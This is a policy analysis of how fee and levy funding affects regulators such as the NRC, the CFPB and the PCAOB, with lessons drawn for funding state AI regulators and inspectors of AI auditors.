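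## Does fee funding give a regulator enough money? Nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, gets a larger share of its money from industry than the FDA does. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the NRC set its fees to cover about 84% of a $971.5 million budget. The fees move most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry, but Congress sets the budget, so they do little to ensure that the NRC has enough money for its work.

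### How the NRC charges

When the NRC works for a particular company, for example by reviewing a reactor design or inspecting a plant, it charges a fee for service and bills by the hour. It covers most of its other costs, such as research and writing rules, through an annual fee on licence holders, which is a levy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives the calculation:

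1. Congress gave the NRC $971.5 million.
2. The NRC subtracted $152.6 million for work that the law excludes from fees, such as some of its international activities.
3. It expected to earn $188.2 million from hourly charges.
4. It divided the rest, $630.6 million after small billing adjustments, among licence holders.

Power reactors owed $527.6 million of that. The NRC split it equally among 95 reactors, so each owed $5.55 million. Each also owed $325,000 towards the cost of overseeing used fuel and closed plants. A small reactor pays as much as a large one, although the new "small modular" designs will pay according to their power once any are running. About 2,200 other licence holders, including medical users and companies that X-ray welds, together owed $47.3 million.

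The NRC set its hourly rate of $337 by dividing its staff and support costs, $788.9 million, by the 2.34 million hours that its 1,582 front-line staff were due to work. Less than half of the $788.9 million is those employees' own pay and benefits. The rest covers managers, computers, rent and other support.

At that rate, a year of one reviewer's time costs about $499,000. If New York's AI office had similar overheads, its $10.4 million would pay for about 21 specialists, roughly half as many as if it had to cover only salaries and benefits.

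### Who sets the total

Congress introduced the annual fees in a 1985 budget act and then raised the share of the NRC's costs that fees had to cover.

| Law | Share of the budget that fees had to cover |
|---|---|
| 1985 budget act | 33%, from fiscal year 1987 |
| 1987 budget act | At least 45%, for 1988 and 1989 |
| 1990 budget act | About 100%, with some exclusions, from 1991 |
| 2001 spending act | Two percentage points less each year from 2001, down to 90% in 2005 |
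| Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (2019) | About 100%, with a longer list of exclusions, from 2021 |

None of these laws lets the NRC set its own budget. In effect, the fees repay the Treasury for money Congress has already allowed the agency to spend. If reactor owners pay a million dollars more, the taxpayers' share falls by the same amount, and the NRC still can't hire more staff.

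The agency can even lose the chance to do work that companies would pay for. The federal government shut down in autumn 2025 because Congress had not passed a budget, and the NRC cited the shutdown as one reason it expected to bill fewer hours that year.

Congress also controls how the NRC uses unspent money from earlier years. Several companies and groups asked the NRC to use this money to reduce the 2026 fees. The NRC replied that it could do so only if Congress directed it to and cut the new budget by the same amount. Congress's only instruction was to spend $12.4 million of the unspent money on a university nuclear programme.

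Jennifer Uhle, a vice-president of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, complained about that programme in a letter to the NRC, *Industry Comments on Fiscal Year 2024 Proposed Fee Rule* (2024). She put the programme's cost to licence holders at $64 million over four years, although the 2019 act excludes it from fees. She also objected that the industry was paying about $6 million a year towards rent for the FDA and the National Institutes of Health. So even when a levy raises plenty of money, some of it may never reach the inspectors.

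The NRC's income has changed a good deal since 2014:

| Fiscal year | Total budget | Hourly charges | Annual fees | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1,055.9 million | $332.5 million | $584.2 million | $279 |
| 2021 | $844.4 million | $190.6 million | $517.4 million | $288 |
| 2026 | $971.5 million | $188.2 million | $630.6 million | $337 |

In 2014, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to recover about 90% of its budget from fees, according to its *Revision of Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2014* (2014). By 2021, fees had to cover the whole budget apart from excluded items, but the budget had fallen by a fifth, to $844.4 million (Reuters Events, *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts*, 2021), and by more than that after inflation.

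The smaller budget may still have been adequate, because the NRC had less to do in those years as plants closed and companies asked for fewer reviews. When fees fell in 2016, ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016) attributed the smaller budget partly to a lower workload and partly to tighter public finances. But the fall in the budget shows that a regulator can face cuts even when industry pays nearly all of its costs.

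The annual fee did protect the NRC when its income from hourly charges dropped. Between 2014 and 2026, that income fell by 43%, but total fee income fell by only 11%. Annual fees were already the larger source of income, and they rose enough to replace about a third of the lost hourly income. An agency that relied on hourly charges alone would have had to shrink whenever companies stopped submitting applications.

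More money doesn't always buy more oversight. The NRC's budget rose by $27.4 million in 2026, but its front-line staff fell by about 7%, mainly because employees took the federal government's deferred resignation offer or left voluntarily for other reasons. Some of the extra money went on construction for an office move. Because overheads were spread across fewer employees, the hourly rate rose from $318 to $337.

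### When plants close

A cost-recovery levy divides a fixed bill among the remaining payers, so each departure raises what the others pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Revision of Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021) gives an example. In 2020, 95 reactors split a bill of $439.0 million, paying $4.621 million each. Then two of them, Duane Arnold in Iowa and Indian Point Unit 3 in New York, left the group.

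If the total had stayed the same, each of the other 93 would have paid $4.720 million, or $99,000 more. The actual fee was $4.749 million, because the total also rose slightly, to $441.7 million. The drop in payers therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the fee increase.

The closures also pushed up the fee because a closed plant needs fewer inspections and licence changes, so the NRC bills it for fewer hours. The agency cut its spending on operating reactors by $12.1 million that year, but its income from hourly charges to them fell by $25.1 million. That income also fell because the NRC had finished some large reviews and the pandemic had kept its inspectors at home.

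With 93 reactors left, the annual fee rose by less than 3%. The effect is much bigger when there are few payers. Most research reactors are exempt from annual fees, and in 2024 only three facilities in their class were paying. Uhle warned that the number was about to fall to two, which would raise each one's share by half if costs stayed the same. The NRC has since moved more of the cost of regulating such facilities onto taxpayers, raising the amount they cover from $1.3 million in 2025 to $7.5 million in 2026. The two remaining payers, one of them a federal agency, each owed $98,200.

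Another class, for companies that extract uranium from ore, has only one private member. That company's annual fee rose from $27,700 to $50,300 in one year, mostly because the NRC was revising its inspection procedures. An AI levy with five or six payers would resemble these small classes more than the power reactor class.

The 2019 act limits this for power reactors. As far as practicable, the annual fee per reactor may not exceed its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation, which was $6.537 million in 2026. If the total charged to reactors stayed at $527.6 million, the fee would pass that limit once the number of reactors fell to 80. The NRC would then have to cut its costs, persuade Congress to pay more, or argue that keeping to the limit was not practicable.

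Such a cap is fair to the companies that stay, but it can leave the regulator short of money when the industry shrinks. An AI law with a similar cap would need to specify who covers the shortfall.

When a reactor joins the list, each of the others also owes less. The Palisades plant in Michigan rejoined in time for the 2026 fees, and without it each of the other reactors would have owed about $59,000 more.

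### Pressure for cuts

Reactor owners have argued that the NRC should shrink because there are fewer plants. In 2014 their trade association called a proposed 7.7% rise in total fees "unjustified" because fewer reactors were operating, Power Magazine's *NEI* reported. Writing for the association in *Industry Comments on Fiscal Year 2021 Proposed Fee Rule*, Uhle (2021) pointed out that annual fees had grown from 62% to 73% of the budget for operating plants since 2016. Uhle argued that fewer plants could not realistically support a budget that was rising for each plant, and that the NRC had known about the closures long enough to plan for them.

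The industry has a point about planning, but a regulator's costs don't fall in proportion to the number of plants. Writing a rule on fire safety takes about as much work for 93 reactors as for 95. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that it needed the activities that annual fees pay for to carry out its safety mission, and that its income from hourly fees depended partly on what companies applied for.

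The companies have had some success. After they asked the NRC to use leftover money to reduce their bills, it proposed using $27.1 million that way in 2024, which kept the reactor fee almost unchanged. They have also objected to the NRC's overheads. According to Uhle, the 2019 act limited corporate support costs to 29% of the agency's budget in 2024, but the agency proposed 30.2%. When a commenter asked in 2026 why support costs had barely fallen even though the NRC had fewer staff, the agency answered that it still had to pay for buildings, computers and security.

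The NRC's budget has fallen since 2014, but its workload fell at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from this lobbying. The industry does have a clear incentive to lobby, because owners save about $105,000 per reactor when the NRC spends $10 million less on operating reactors.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has concentrated on how the NRC explains and collects its fees. In 2017 GAO found that the NRC's published calculations did not fully explain the fees. A year later it described long-standing billing problems, including about $24 million that the NRC had failed to bill in 2011 and 2012. GAO's *Fee-Setting, Billing, and Budgeting Processes Have Improved* (2020) reported that the NRC had made its methods clearer, but GAO still wanted more transparency so that companies could plan their budgets.

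The NRC says it has improved its published calculations every year since 2019. By 2021 it had also finished 39 of 40 planned changes to its fee system. Companies that have to pay whatever a regulator costs can reasonably demand to see the calculation.

### Hourly bills and new designs

Hourly billing is a heavy burden for companies developing a new kind of reactor. They pay while the NRC reviews the design, long before they sell any electricity. They can't be sure how many hours the review will take, and if the reviewers are slow, they pay for the extra hours. A review with 40,000 billed hours would cost $13.5 million at the standard rate.

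In 2021 operators and analysts told Reuters Events that the fees were stifling innovation. The same year, a commenter from Hybrid Power Technologies complained that the hourly charge of $288 added up to more over a year than the US president's salary. Over 1,510 hours it comes to about $435,000, and the president earns $400,000. The NRC replied that no private firm does an equivalent job and that the law requires it to recover its full costs.

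These complaints do not show how many designs the fees have kept off the market. A large reactor costs billions of dollars to build, so the price of the review is unlikely to decide whether a company goes ahead. The price matters more for very small reactors. Uhle wanted licensing and oversight of these reactors to cost less than 1% of the total cost of making and running them.

Congress responded in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which gives applicants with advanced reactors a lower hourly rate from October 2025. The lower rate covers the pay of the staff who do the work, but not overheads. At the 2026 rate of $154 an hour, the 40,000-hour review would cost $6.2 million. When a commenter asked whether existing plants would have to make up the difference, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered that the law excludes those overheads from fees, so taxpayers pay for them. The excluded overheads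 came to $19.4 million in 2026.

An AI regulator that charged for each test would face the same problem, because a $1 million fee for testing a model would burden a start-up far more than Google. Legislators could fund small developers' tests with a levy on large developers or, as Congress did for reactors, with taxes. If they lowered the fee without replacing the lost revenue, the regulator would have to do the same work with a smaller budget.

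### Caps on the cost of a review

President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order telling the NRC to set fixed deadlines for its decisions and to enforce them by capping its fees. The deadlines are still to come, but the caps took effect on October 1, 2026. Each type of review has a maximum fee, and the NRC must set a lower cap for a particular application where it can. It may raise a cap only if the applicant causes substantial delay or significant extra work through an action or failure to act that a diligent applicant could have controlled.

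The NRC has promised to finish any review that goes over a cap through no fault of the applicant, without charging the excess to that company or any other licence holder. It considers such overruns unlikely, but if one happened, the extra hours would have to come out of other work, because Congress will already have fixed the agency's budget for the year.

Some commenters feared that staff would avoid work that might take a review over its cap. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes new nuclear energy, generally supports reforming the fees. But in its *Public Comment on NRC's Fee Schedules* (2026), it doubted that caps would make the NRC more efficient, raised legal concerns about them and wanted the agency to drop them. The NRC disagreed, arguing that caps would push its staff to find important safety problems early.

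The caps are only two months old, so nobody can know yet who is right. Given the FDA's experience with deadlines, one useful check would be whether designs whose reviews finish just below a cap have more safety problems later.

### The regulator that Congress took out of the annual budget

Congress tried to spare the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer law against banks and other lenders, yearly arguments over its budget. The 2010 act that created the bureau lets its director request whatever the bureau reasonably needs, up to a limit, from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The bureau therefore depends neither on an annual vote nor on fees from the firms it oversees.

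Payday lenders' trade groups challenged this arrangement, arguing that it violated the constitutional rule that the government may spend money only under an appropriation made by law. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the challenge 7–2. It held that a law counts as an appropriation if it identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which the government may spend it. Congress does not have to renew that permission every year, so it could probably also let a federal AI regulator spend the proceeds of a levy without an annual vote.

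The ruling left Congress free to change the amount. In July 2025, Congress lowered the bureau's limit from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. This cut the maximum the bureau could request by 46%.

A second threat came from the bureau's own acting director, Russell Vought, who wanted to shrink it. The Federal Reserve had begun to lose money when interest rates rose. In November 2025 the Justice Department's legal office concluded that the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which fund the bureau, meant its profits, and that the bureau therefore had nothing to draw on, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026). Vought relied on that opinion and refused to ask for more money.

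Three federal courts have rejected this reading. In December 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled that "earnings" meant revenue and called the lapse in funding "manufactured by the defendants", as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules* reported. Judge Edward Davila reached the same conclusion in California in March 2026. Alan Kaplinsky, a lawyer who follows the bureau closely, explained the reasoning in Federal News Network's *A court decision has strengthened the CFPB's footing* (2026), saying that Congress was unlikely to have wanted the bureau's budget to depend on the central bank's profits.

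Kaplinsky thought "earnings" meant profits. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) also defends that view and argues that the judge's reading creates its own constitutional problem. The administration appealed the California ruling in May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB surprisingly appeals Judge Davila's funding decision to the Ninth Circuit* (2026).

In September an Oregon court ruled for 22 states and the District of Columbia, and was the first to find that the refusal also violated the constitutional separation of powers. The administration had already suspended the policy, which had almost closed the bureau the year before, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*.

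The bureau survived, but its design had a weakness that an annual budget does not. Congress had protected the bureau from future legislators by giving its director more control. The bureau receives money only when the director asks for it, and a president can install a director who won't ask.

### What makes the money adequate

The NRC and the CFPB ran into trouble for different reasons, and New York's AI office combines features of both arrangements.

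| | NRC | CFPB | New York's AI office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the total? | Congress, every year | The director, up to a limit in law | The legislature, through the state budget |
| Who can stop the agency spending? | Congress | A director who does not ask for the money | The legislature |
| How does the amount adjust? | Fees follow the budget | The limit rises with inflation | Developers' pro rata shares follow the state's costs |

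How the regulator's total budget is set matters most, since the NRC's experience suggests that fee payers will focus their lobbying there. A legal minimum would help, as would requiring the regulator to publish its own estimate of what it needs. Legislators could still give it less, but voters could see the size of the shortfall.

**Permission to spend** determines whether a regulator gets its money on time. An AI regulator would have more secure funding if the law let it spend its levy without an annual vote and keep any unspent money. It could then keep testing models during a government shutdown. To avoid the CFPB's problem, the law should require developers to pay on a fixed date, whether or not the head of the agency asks them to.

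**Adjustment** is harder for AI than for nuclear power, because the work may grow much faster than prices. If a regulator starts with $50 million and its workload grows by 30% a year, it needs about $110 million after three years. A limit that rose with 3% inflation would allow it less than $55 million. A levy based on costs could cover all of it, but only if legislators first approved the larger budget.

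When fees cover all of a regulator's costs, approving its budget request costs taxpayers almost nothing, so legislators who refuse can't claim to be saving public money. They may still refuse for other reasons, such as doubting that a new agency can hire quickly enough.

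## Can a levy-funded inspector keep client-paid auditors honest? The PCAOB

After Enron collapsed, Congress let listed companies keep paying their own auditors but created a body to inspect the auditors' work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) opened in 2003, and a levy on companies and brokerage firms pays for nearly all of its budget. Several studies suggest that audits improved once inspectors could check them. But inspectors still find serious gaps in many of the audits they examine, and the levy has not protected the board from officials who want to shrink it.

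### The independence rules

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB, also requires a committee of independent directors on the client's board to hire the auditor, agree the fee and oversee the audit. The Act bars the auditor from keeping the client's books, designing its financial computer systems, valuing its assets or selling it several other kinds of consulting. The auditor can still give tax advice if the committee approves.

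The lead partner on an audit and the partner who reviews the work must both hand over to colleagues after five years. A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year.

None of this stops one firm from auditing the same company for decades. In 2011 the PCAOB asked whether companies should have to change audit firms periodically. Accounting firms and many companies objected, the House of Representatives voted 321–62 in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the board dropped the idea. A firm that upsets a client can therefore still lose many years of fees, so the inspectors have to give it a reason to take that risk.

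### The accounting support fee

The levy that funds the PCAOB is called the accounting support fee. The PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* lists three groups that pay it:

- companies whose shares were worth more than $75 million on average in the previous year
- investment funds worth more than $500 million
- brokers and dealers with more than $5 million in net capital, which is roughly what a firm would have left if it paid its debts from assets it could sell quickly

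The PCAOB first divides the total between two groups, companies and funds, and brokers and dealers. By law, the companies and funds then split their share in proportion to market value, and the brokers and dealers split theirs in proportion to net capital. For 2026, companies and funds owe $280.3 million and brokers and dealers owe $25.7 million, according to the SEC (2026), which supervises both the PCAOB and FINRA.

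To find one company's share, the board divides the company's average market value by the combined value of all the companies and funds that pay, then multiplies the result by $280.3 million. It counts only 10% of a fund's value, as the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Suppose the combined value is $60 trillion:

| Payer | Value counted | Share of the total | Fee for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
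| Company worth $600 billion | $600 billion | 1% | $2.8 million |
| Company worth $6 billion | $6 billion | 0.01% | $28,000 |
| Fund worth $6 billion | $600 million | 0.001% | $2,800 |
| Company worth $76 million | $76 million | 0.0001% | $355 |

For most companies this is a small sum compared with the cost of the audit, which averaged $3.26 million for listed companies in 2024. The board collects only what its budget requires, so if every share price doubled, no company's levy would change.

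The PCAOB also has far more payers than an AI levy would. In its first year it billed about 5,200 companies and 3,300 funds, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Notifies Public Companies What Oversight Will Cost* (2003). Nearly 62% of them owed $1,000 or less, while the largest 1,000 owed about 87% of the total.

A company that doesn't pay its fee breaks the law, but the board has a quicker way to collect: an auditor may not give a clean opinion on a company's accounts while its fee is overdue. The rule allows a one-time exception for a company that needs the opinion for an urgent filing, and the board ignores debts under $50. Listed companies can hardly do without an audit, so most have a strong reason to pay on time. Illinois could copy this rule, since it will have both a levy and compulsory audits from 2028.

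### The audit firms don't pay the levy

The firms that the PCAOB inspects contribute almost nothing to its budget. Each pays a fee to register and a smaller fee every year. The PCAOB's *Application Fees* gives the registration fee as $500 to $390,000, depending on how many listed clients the firm has. In the 2025 budget, registration and annual fees cover about $1.3 million, or 0.3%, of the $399.7 million in planned spending.

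The design matters because the four largest audit firms have about 69% of the American market. If audit firms paid the levy in proportion to their business, each of the four would provide about 17% of the PCAOB's income on average, a larger share than Washington Mutual provided at the Office of Thrift Supervision. Under the current design, a harsh inspection can cost the board only a trivial amount.

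The board doesn't gain financially from imposing fines either, because under the U.S. Code's *Funding*, the money goes to scholarships for accounting students. The board may seek other income only if the SEC judges that the new source would not threaten its independence.

Charging the clients has its own weakness, because they also hire the auditors, and a manager who wants flattering accounts would not want a strict inspector. But shareholders ultimately bear both the fee and the losses from false accounts, so they have a reason to want the inspector to do a good job. Under an AI levy, a developer's shareholders would have less reason to want this, because they would bear only part of the harm from a bad audit.

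### How the SEC controls the budget

The SEC has to approve the PCAOB's budget, but Congress does not vote on it. The review of the 2026 budget took about ten months. The board described its plans to the SEC in March 2025, received guidance and then submitted a preliminary budget. SEC staff reviewed the figures with the board's staff, and the SEC responded on November 26 with a "passback" letter. The board adopted a budget on December 19, and the SEC approved it on January 22, 2026, three weeks into the year it covers.

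The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) attributes the late letter to that autumn's federal government shutdown. So the PCAOB had to wait for an agency that needs an appropriation, even though the PCAOB itself doesn't.

The White House budget office has decided that automatic spending cuts under a federal deficit law apply to the PCAOB, even though the Sarbanes-Oxley Act states that the board's fees are not public money. The board had to hold back $22.8 million in 2025 and must hold back $20.6 million, or 5.7% of its budget, in 2026. It gets each sum back the following year, so the requirement works more like a forced reserve than a cut. The 2026 levy falls by $2.2 million, the difference between the two sums.

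### What the inspectors do

The PCAOB inspects every firm that audits more than 100 listed companies each year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. They also look at how the firm trains its staff and checks the quality of its audits.

The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year, and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. This gives a firm a reason to improve quickly, but clients and investors may never learn about a weakness that the firm corrected within the year.

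Inspecting audits takes a lot of people. The PCAOB has more than 500 inspectors, and in 2025 they reviewed over 880 audits at more than 200 firms, according to Accounting Today's *Most PCAOB-registered firms didn't do audits*. That is fewer than two audits per inspector. The board's total spending that year was a little over $400,000 per audit reviewed, though it also covered enforcement and writing standards.

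### Did audits improve?

Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some worked in countries that let PCAOB inspectors in, and others worked in countries that kept them out, as China did at the time. Clients chose and paid the auditors in both groups.

Auditors subject to PCAOB inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation. The study compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not, so some of the effect may come from the mere possibility of an inspection.

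The comparison has limits, because countries that shut out American inspectors may differ in other ways, such as how well their own regulators work. More warnings also don't necessarily mean more accurate ones, since an auditor who expects an inspection might issue a doubtful warning to be safe.

Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) instead studied how investors react to companies' reported profits. When profits differ from what investors expected, they should react more strongly, moving the share price further, if they trust the accounts than if they suspect the figures are wrong. Inspections began to affect companies at different times, depending on who audited them and when their financial year ended, so the researchers could compare companies already under the new system with others that were not.

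Share prices reacted significantly more to surprising profits after inspections began. Investors also traded more when companies filed their annual reports. Because inspections started at different times, an event that affected every company at once, such as the end of the Enron scandal, is a less likely explanation. But the study measures what investors believed, and they could have trusted audits more only because the government had promised to check them.

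China later provided a rough test of what happens without inspections. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove companies from American stock markets if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors, and in 2022 China gave the PCAOB access. The inspectors examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven. The sample is tiny, and the board pointed out that firms often do badly in a first inspection, but the result is what one would expect if Lamoreaux is right.

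Inspections can also change which firms do the auditing. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the American market between 2001 and 2008, and that the firms that left had done worse work than those that stayed. Daniel Aobdia and Nemit Shroff (2017) found that foreign auditors gained market share after the PCAOB published reports on them. Good auditors may therefore welcome inspections, because clients can use the reports to tell good auditors from bad ones.

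Unlike the Gujarat reform, PCAOB inspections leave the client to choose and pay its auditor, so these studies are more relevant to a law like the one in Illinois. They show that an inspector can improve audits the client pays for, but they don't measure how much better those audits would be if someone else hired the auditor.

### The dispute over deficiency rates

Critics of the PCAOB often quote its own inspectors, who found serious deficiencies in about 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024.

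A deficiency of this kind means the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still have been accurate.

The rates also do not describe audits in general, because inspectors mostly choose audits they expect to have problems. Suppose 100 of 1,000 audits are difficult. If 40% of the difficult audits and 5% of the others are deficient, the true rate is 8.5%, but inspectors who looked only at the difficult ones would report 40%. The reported rate could also rise from one year to the next because inspectors had become better at picking out deficient audits.

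In *Twenty Years, Forty %?* (2023), SEC commissioner Hester Peirce called a deficiency rate of about 40% troubling and argued that the companies paying for the PCAOB deserved to know how well it was working. Two years later, a board member used falling rates to argue for a smaller budget. The PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* also argues that the board would need fewer inspectors if they focused on firms' quality systems and spent less time on individual audits.

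So people have cited both high and low rates as reasons to spend less. A persistently high rate could mean that inspections don't work, and a low one could mean that auditors need less checking, so no result would reliably protect an inspector's budget. To help find out what the rates mean, the PCAOB could inspect 200 randomly chosen audits every year, in addition to the risky ones. It could then track audit quality without wondering whether its choice of audits had changed the figures.

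### The KPMG leak

In 2015 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired a PCAOB inspection official who brought confidential information about which audits the inspectors planned to examine. Over the next two years, two other PCAOB employees passed on more of these plans. One later took a job at KPMG, and the other hoped to.

KPMG had done badly in recent inspections. Once senior partners knew which audits the inspectors would ask for, they had staff quietly re-review some of them and improve the paperwork. The scheme ended in 2017, after a partner reported it inside the firm and KPMG told the authorities. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for the scheme and for employees' cheating on internal training exams.

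The way the PCAOB is funded could not have prevented this. KPMG paid almost none of the board's budget and could not threaten the rest, but it could offer inspectors well-paid jobs. The PCAOB needs people who understand large audits, and most of them learned the work at the firms it inspects.

The leak does suggest that KPMG feared the inspectors, which auditors in Gujarat had little reason to do before the reform.

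### The attempt to abolish the board

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have closed the PCAOB, moved its duties to the SEC and ended the accounting support fee. Republicans had put the proposal in a budget bill so that the Senate could pass it without Democratic votes. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, the official who interprets its rules, advised that the proposal did not qualify for such a bill, and the final law left it out.

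Supporters of the merger could argue that the SEC already appoints the board, approves its rules and sets its budget, so a separate organisation with higher salaries is an expensive duplicate. Opponents worried that experienced inspectors would leave and that the SEC would have to negotiate access to foreign auditors again. The merger would also have removed the levy's main advantage, because inspections would have had to compete with the SEC's other work for money that Congress approves each year.

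The board survived but has since become smaller:

| Year | Budget | Accounting support fee |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $399.7 million | $374.9 million |
| 2026 | $362.1 million | $306.0 million |
| 2027 | $350 million, if the SEC approves | Not yet approved |

The levy fell by 18% in 2026, twice the percentage cut in the budget. A company with a 1% share of the levy saved about $660,000, but one with a 0.01% share saved only $6,600, hardly enough to justify a lobbying campaign.

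The SEC wanted the cuts. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said that the levy "functions as a tax" on companies and brokers, and that spending discipline would make the PCAOB more effective. The 2026 budget cut the board chair's pay by 52% and the other members' pay by 42%. It also cut $6 million from inspections and $4 million from enforcement, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'*. The PCAOB expected its staff to shrink from 864 to 817 by the end of the year, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*.

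In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three new members. Logothetis had spent forty years at EY, another of the four largest audit firms, before retiring in 2019, according to the SEC (2026). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows this. At most two of the five members may be accountants by profession, and a chair who is one of them must have been out of practice for at least five years.

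Enforcement had already slowed. The board completed 37 actions in 2025, 27% fewer than in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. Of the 33 that concerned audit performance, about 24 came in the first half of the year, before the board's previous chair left in July.

Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board, under its new leadership, has proposed dropping a rule that would make the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026) describes the five-year plan that the board approved in November, which directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable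 financial damage. Under that plan, auditors may be less likely to be punished for careless work that happens to miss nothing important.

Audit firms have reason to like several of these changes, but that alone doesn't prove regulatory capture. A smaller board could still do its work well if the new inspections of quality systems catch as much as the old inspections did.

The episode shows that the source of the board's money mattered little. No payer had to withhold funds, because the SEC can cut the board's budget and, since a Supreme Court decision in 2010, remove its members at will. SEC chairs from both parties have used their power over the board, and the SEC removed an earlier PCAOB chair in 2021, soon after a Democratic administration took office.

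### Britain's Financial Reporting Council

Britain's equivalent, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), does take money from the profession it inspects. The Companies Act 2006 obliges auditors to contribute through professional bodies such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales. These contributions pay for reviewing audits, taking action against auditors and setting standards, according to the FRC's *Funding*.

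The FRC also charges a much wider range of organisations than the PCAOB does:

| Who pays | PCAOB | FRC |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Small registration and annual fees | A compulsory contribution through professional bodies |
| Listed companies | In proportion to market value, above $75 million | By market value, at a lower rate for larger companies |
| Large private companies | Generally nothing | By turnover, from £500 million, with a 50% discount |
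| Public bodies | Nothing | By annual spending, with a 75% discount |
| Pension schemes | Nothing | £3.40 per 100 members, from 5,000 members |

A pension scheme with 50,000 members would pay £1,700. Insurers pay 0.96% on top of certain fees they already owe Britain's financial regulators. The FRC can justify charging these groups because it sets standards for actuaries, whose calculations insurers and pension schemes depend on, and because pension schemes lose money when a company's accounts are false.

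Some of this money has lacked firm legal backing, because the FRC collects from groups other than auditors by agreement with the government. Sir John Kingman, who reviewed the regulator for ministers in 2018, criticised its reliance on voluntary contributions and wanted a new regulator with a levy set in law. His review followed the collapse of the construction company Carillion, whose audited accounts had given little warning of its debts. The review also found the FRC too close to the firms it oversaw.

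The auditors' contributions may explain that closeness, but so may the FRC's long-standing personal ties to the profession, and nobody has separated the two effects. The British case is therefore a reason to be wary of charging the inspected firms, but it doesn't show how much harm this does. It more clearly supports spreading a levy widely, because an inspector funded by companies, insurers and pension schemes can lose one group's goodwill and still pay its staff.

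### What an inspector of AI auditors would need

A PCAOB for AI could not raise money the way the PCAOB does. The PCAOB can leave audit firms out of its levy because it can charge thousands of their clients. If three firms audited five frontier developers, an inspector funded equally by the audit firms would depend on each for a third of its income, and one funded equally by the developers would depend on each for a fifth.

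Developers could afford to fund the inspector. Twenty specialists might cost $500,000 each per year, about what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would charge for a year of a reviewer's time. The total would be $10 million a year, or $2 million from each of five developers. For a developer already paying $10 million for its audit, inspection would add 20% to the bill.

That inspector would be tiny, but it could hardly be smaller. At the PCAOB's ratio of inspectors to audits, three people could check all five developers, but a team of three could not include experts in cybersecurity, biological weapons, machine learning and auditing, or repeat many tests. A government could reduce the cost by putting the inspectors inside an existing agency that already has such experts and many sources of funding.

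An AI inspector would also need a reserve more than the PCAOB does. Under its *Section 7. Funding*, the PCAOB cannot raise other companies' shares when it corrects one company's, so it absorbs the loss. This is rarely a problem with thousands of payers, but if only five developers funded the inspector, a successful challenge by one of them could leave it a fifth short of its budget.

One advantage of having few clients is that the inspector could review every audit. The stolen list was valuable to KPMG because inspectors reviewed only some of its audits. If they reviewed every audit, the only secret worth stealing would be which tests they planned to repeat, and they could choose those at random on the day they arrived.

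The inspectors would need to see what the auditor saw. Because Illinois lets developers forbid notes and copies, there might be no working papers to inspect. The state would have to require auditors to keep their evidence, if necessary on the developer's premises, along with a copy of the model they tested. Congress got PCAOB inspectors access in China by making it a condition of selling shares in the United States. A state could make inspectors' access a condition of selling a frontier model in that state.

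Inspectors also need a standard for judging audits. When the PCAOB faults an auditor for having too little evidence, it relies on detailed rules about how much an audit requires. Until AI auditing has such rules, an inspector could check whether an auditor had run the tests it reported, but would struggle to say whether it had run enough.

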